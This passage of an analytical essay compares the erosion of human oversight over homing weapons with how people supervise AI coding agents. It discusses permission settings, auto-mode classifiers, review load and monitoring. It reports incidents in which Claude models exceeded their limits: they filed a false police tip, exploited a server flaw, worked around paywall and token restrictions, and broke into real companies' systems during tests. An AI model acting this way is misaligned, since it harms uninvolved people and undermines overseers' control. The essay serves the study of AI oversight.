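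Control spread among many people can also fail when information is lost between them. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a drone crew watched three vehicles for much of a morning. Analysts reported seeing children, but the crew did not tell the troops who would decide whether to attack, and the attack caused 23 civilian casualties. According to CNA, a radar aircraft had reported the F/A-18 as friendly before Patriot shot it down, but Patriot's computer did not match that report to its own track of the jet.

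*Autonomous control is human control* (2018), an essay on the ICRC's blog, suggests treating human involvement as a requirement separate from control. That distinction would help here, because the planners of the Zaporizhzhia attack controlled a good deal, but no person was involved when the drone arrived.

### What "erosion" claims

People who say oversight eroded often combine three claims: that decisions moved to weapons, that nobody openly chose this, and that the results got worse. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

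Decisions did move from crews to weapons. Work and his critics disagree about whether this matters, but none of them disputes that a CAPTOR mine did things that a Fido crew had done.

The shift of targeting decisions to weapons was partly chosen in the open. Fido was secret, but GAO criticised TASM's targeting in a public report, many governments negotiated the cluster munitions treaty, and the Pentagon published its directive. CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) notes that government delegates were then meeting at the UN on autonomous weapons for the fifth year in a row.

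It is fairer as a description of what people argued about. GAO asked whether TASM would hit its target, the treaty's drafters worried about duds, and the United States objected to who was buying the Harpy. Until about 2012, public debates rarely asked whether a person or a weapon should pick the target. Governments have since discussed the question at length, but Bode and Watts point out that the UN talks have mostly been about future weapons rather than those already in service. Patriot fits the word best, because nobody ever decided that crews should stop checking the computer.

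There is no good evidence that results got worse overall. Accuracy improved greatly, and forces have fired thousands of HARMs with few known civilian deaths. Results most clearly worsened when a military used a weapon outside the setting that had made it safe, as with Patriot in 2003 and the Sensor Fuzed Weapon in Yemen.

### When militaries took decisions back

In at least five cases, militaries returned decisions to people or gave up weapons that had taken decisions from them. We would expect fewer such cases if oversight had eroded steadily.

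| Step back | What it cost | What happened later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS | A weapon that had worked in tests | No known revival |
| The US Navy withdrew TASM in 1994 | Little, with the Soviet fleet gone | It is buying a Tomahawk with a seeker again |
| Harop's designers added an operator | Nothing, and it could hit more kinds of target | The company kept selling the Harpy as well |
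| The RAF withheld Brimstone's radar-only mode in Afghanistan | Little, once it had the laser version | It used the mode in Libya in 2011 |
| The US Air Force took over approval of Patriot shots in 2003 | In effect, the missile defence | The rule still applied in 2017 |

These cases show that oversight did not decline steadily. They are weaker evidence of restraint, because in three of the five the force gave up little or nothing. The Patriot order is the strongest evidence, since commanders gave up a working defence without knowing that Iraq would fire no more missiles that mattered, though they gave the order only after two shootdowns.

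A force can also undo such a step quickly, as the RAF did with Brimstone in Libya. As more weapons become able to select targets, human control over them consists increasingly of orders and settings, and a commander can change these much faster than anyone can change a seeker.

### What the record of incidents leaves out

Almost nobody publishes how many times a weapon has been fired. Four anti-ship missiles that hit the wrong ship would mean an error rate of 4 percent if forces had fired 100 in all, and 0.4 percent if they had fired 1,000. A clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because a weapon that hits the wrong object on 3 percent of its shots still has about a 5 percent chance of firing 100 times without a mistake.

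Secrecy makes the public record unreliable. Companies and ministries rarely report failed tests, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that this affects their own catalogue. They also cite evidence that manufacturers exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to customers and play it down at the UN, so a public description may overstate or understate what the weapon does, depending on its intended audience.

The first public account of even a well-known incident can be false. Crowe first told the public that Iran Air 655 was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that investigators found it was climbing and inside the corridor. They could correct him because Aegis had recorded the encounter.

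Few of the other weapons left a comparable record. When a torpedo sank the U-boat that fired it, nobody was left to report it, and the drones near Bakhmut sent back no video. Shooting down an airliner also brings an international inquiry, while hitting a lorry in a war zone usually doesn't. The count of known incidents therefore probably misses more mistakes by weapons that nobody was watching than by weapons with an operator.

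## What the record predicts for delegation to AI agents

Few homing weapons left a record of what they did, but a company that runs AI agents can log nearly every step. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little or no approval of each one. The best-documented agents write software. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it originally asked permission before each edit or command.

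The weapons record suggests six predictions about how people will supervise such agents.

| Prediction | Case behind it | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People move from approving single actions to approving classes of action | Fido to CAPTOR | The share of actions approved one by one holds steady |
| Speed and volume drive the move | Patriot against ballistic missiles | People delegate just as much when there is little to check |
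| A mode meant for exceptional cases becomes normal | Patriot's automatic mode | The mode stays rare |
| Reviewers lose skill | Patriot crews | Experienced reviewers catch more errors |
| Rules follow existing practice | The Pentagon's 2012 directive | New rules forbid what many users already do |
| People take decisions back after visible, costly errors | The Patriot order of 2003 | Delegation continues unchanged after such errors |

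Much of the evidence on AI agents already exists, so a match between it and the record of homing weapons counts for less than a successful forecast would. Ordinary work habits could also explain some of that evidence without the comparison to torpedoes.

### Approving classes of action

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent. According to the study, part of the rise may come from users changing a default they never liked. Users who dislike delegating may also have stopped using the tool before reaching 750 sessions.

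Settings files are stronger evidence of delegation, because users can write rules in them that approve a whole kind of command in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands. Most of these rules were very broad. About 43 percent of users let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which allows it to do almost anything, and another 5 percent allowed every shell command.

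Like a CAPTOR crew, these users approve a class of cases and leave each individual case to the machine. But they rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. This supports the view that people keep control of the important decisions.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds that humans remain involved as parts of AI research become automated, and that the research as a whole has not sped up significantly. But "involved" could mean anything from close supervision to a one-line request, so this is weak evidence of how much people still check the work.

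### More code than people can review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests, which are code changes accepted into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

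The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The table applies the human review rates to the growing volume.

| For every 100 changes in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
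| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |

The reviewers did much more work than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew ninefold because there was more code than they could read.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues note that many defects do not lead to reversals, and that this company, with its unlimited AI budgets, was an unusually favourable setting for AI.

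*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey and interviews, suggests that cause runs in the same direction here, and that a rising volume of changes may push developers to use AI for review. Its correlations can't prove this, and they don't support the idea that AI review solves the volume problem.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public AI code of 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap vanished when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Whether people review a change may therefore depend more on who submits it than on whether AI wrote it. Review comments per thousand lines also fell on changes with no sign of AI, so reviewers seem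 to have become less attentive to all changes.

Long unsupervised runs are still unusual. In Anthropic's autonomy study, the median stretch of work by Claude Code stayed at about 45 seconds between October 2025 and January 2026, while the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

### From exception to default

Anthropic gave the name "dangerously-skip-permissions" to the Claude Code setting that turns off every permission prompt. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the setting as unsafe in most situations. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. As with Patriot's automatic mode, users had made a discouraged setting part of normal work.

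Anthropic then offered a replacement called auto mode, in which a program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview on 24 March. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August, less than five months later, whereas Patriot's automatic mode took about seven years to go from discouraged to standard.

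The Army's test results should have made it wary of Patriot's computer, but Anthropic's results favoured the software. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

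People blocked only six commands that auto mode allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so human approval would have added about half a percentage point.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because its product is more useful when it runs for longer. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, so people guarding their own work may do better. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch less than half as many as the classifier. The mode did become normal, as the Patriot case would lead us to expect, but this evidence suggests that it replaced a very weak safeguard with a stronger one.

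The commonly quoted approval rates are weaker evidence, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites Anthropic's earlier figure that users approved 93 percent of prompts and argues that this is not a meaningful check. By August the figure was 97 percent.

### Do reviewers lose skill?

Anthropic's testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like fatigue, which may go away after a night's sleep. Patriot operators lost skill more slowly, through lack of practice.

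Evidence over longer periods points the other way, if anything. New Claude Code users interrupted the agent in about 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder, a technology news site, calls the increase slight. Interruptions are also a poor measure of skill. Users said they interrupted to add missing context or corrections in 32 percent of cases, but in 17 percent the reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

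At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month while silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers practiced careful review as much as before, but it became a smaller part of their job. This prediction has the least support of the six. A proper test would plant known errors every few months in the changes that the same reviewers check, and apparently nobody has published one.

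### Rules that follow practice

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in its autonomy study against rules that would require people to approve every action, partly because experienced users had already stopped doing so. The company cited users' habits again in August, when it changed the default. The Pentagon's exemptions similarly covered weapons it already had. The software company that He and colleagues studied also began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval late in the period, when human review was already declining.

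But auto mode suspends users' broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because those rules would let commands bypass the classifier. It is also designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. In these respects the new default is stricter than the settings nearly half of command-line users had chosen. Users' choices influenced the default but did not fully determine it. One company sets these rules and can change them without a vote or a public hearing.

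### A false tip and a retreat

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and falsely claimed that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The instructions allowed an action that Anthropic had not intended, much as a seeker's target profile can match objects that its designers did not mean to include.

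The police site marked the tip as spam. The police learned where it came from only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed this case with others on 9 October. Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

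More serious incidents had become public that summer. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

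As predicted, people took decisions back, but only where the errors had happened. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI slowed or paused some work and that "neither is stopping". Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that outside security tests stopped and then restarted under new controls.

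Over the same months, Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in ordinary use. It announced the new default for Claude Code on 7 August, three days after the British report. On 22 October, 13 days after disclosing the false tip, it said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. These policies can be consistent because the models in the summer's security tests ran without their usual cyber safeguards. But the pullback was about as narrow as the RAF's with Brimstone, when the RAF kept the missile's radar-only mode for use in another war.

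Whether the mistake was noticed seems to have mattered more than how much harm it did. The false tip did little damage, and there would have been no retreat if Anthropic had not searched its own records.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies a similar argument to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI takes over these roles one by one, institutions gradually lose a reason to respond to human wishes. This can happen even if each step makes sense to whoever takes it and no AI system rebels.

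In a comment on the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this would happen if developers could make each AI system do what its designers intend at little extra cost. He worried more about a few people using AI to seize power. If he is right, the number of decisions people hand over matters much less than whether the systems do what people intend.

The weapons record supports the first half of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because armed forces did accept a long series of steps that each made sense. It gives less support to the second half, that people can't reverse those steps. Commanders took decisions back several times, but they could do so by giving an order, and nobody has that kind of authority over an economy.

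He and colleagues found the mechanism on a small scale. The company measured success by the number of merged changes, which rose while human review declined, so managers got no warning from that measure. The incidents of 2026 show that developers had not yet met Greenblatt's condition.

### Where agents differ from seekers

A seeker looks for targets that fit one narrow profile, while an agent's task can be open-ended. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a model that could not reach the fictional target it was supposed to attack, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. A HARM that loses its radar may also look for another target, but only another radar. People kept the choice of target class throughout the weapons record, and with agents they may lose even that. This makes erosion of human control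 more likely, because a permission broad enough to be useful also covers actions that nobody thought of.

Logs make erosion less likely if someone reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after the July disclosures, the company found that its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed an incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged, and found no further cases as severe. At a minute each, reading those 9.2 million would have taken one person more than 70 working years. Logs let people investigate errors whose evidence would have been lost with a torpedo, but at this scale software also does most of the reading.

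Most agent actions are reversible, which makes most mistakes less harmful but also makes delegation easier to accept and the erosion of human control more likely. Anthropic's autonomy study estimated that only 0.8 percent of nearly a million sampled actions were irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Yet if each action carried that chance independently, an agent taking 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one irreversible action.

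An agent can usually be stopped, and no enemy is jamming its link to the user. Drone makers' best reason for removing the pilot therefore doesn't apply, which makes erosion of human control less likely. Speed remains a problem. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time, but an agent can do a great deal in half an hour.

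Agents can also stop themselves for reasons that nobody wrote into a profile, which no seeker in the weapons record could do. The model that broke into the company's application ended its attack during part of the test, after recognising that the cloud account it had reached had no connection with its task. This ability is a useful extra protection but a poor one to rely on, because the model had already done the damage by the time it stopped.

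### Safeguards

The weapons cases support limits that a machine cannot ignore or get around by persuasion. Fido's depth gauge kept it away from ships whatever its hydrophones picked up. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and September, the models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Their instructions did not limit where they could act, but blocked network connections and accounts with narrow permissions would have, if someone had tested them first.

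Time limits matter for the same reason that a weapon's long search is riskier than a short one. A permission could expire when the task ends, so that a rule written for one morning's work doesn't still apply months later. People can also limit where an agent acts without approval according to who would be affected. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to manual approval for work that affects other teams.

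The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon to stop or ask for input if it can't finish within its limits. Similarly, Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. But the person who then has to decide, possibly late in a long session, sees the kind of prompt that testers nearly always approved. It would be better for the agent to explain what it was trying to do and offer a revised plan, since users reject plans 13 times as often as single requests.

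Whoever gives an agent more freedom should also record why, as the 2023 directive requires of officials who exempt a weapon from review. In its August announcement, Anthropic gave its evidence in detail but named no result that would make it change the default back. A user who clicks "don't ask again" records no reason. It would be most useful to record the conditions that made the step seem safe. If the Army had written in 1991 that automatic fire was acceptable when there were many missiles and few friendly aircraft nearby, officers planning the 2003 invasion could have seen that neither condition would hold.
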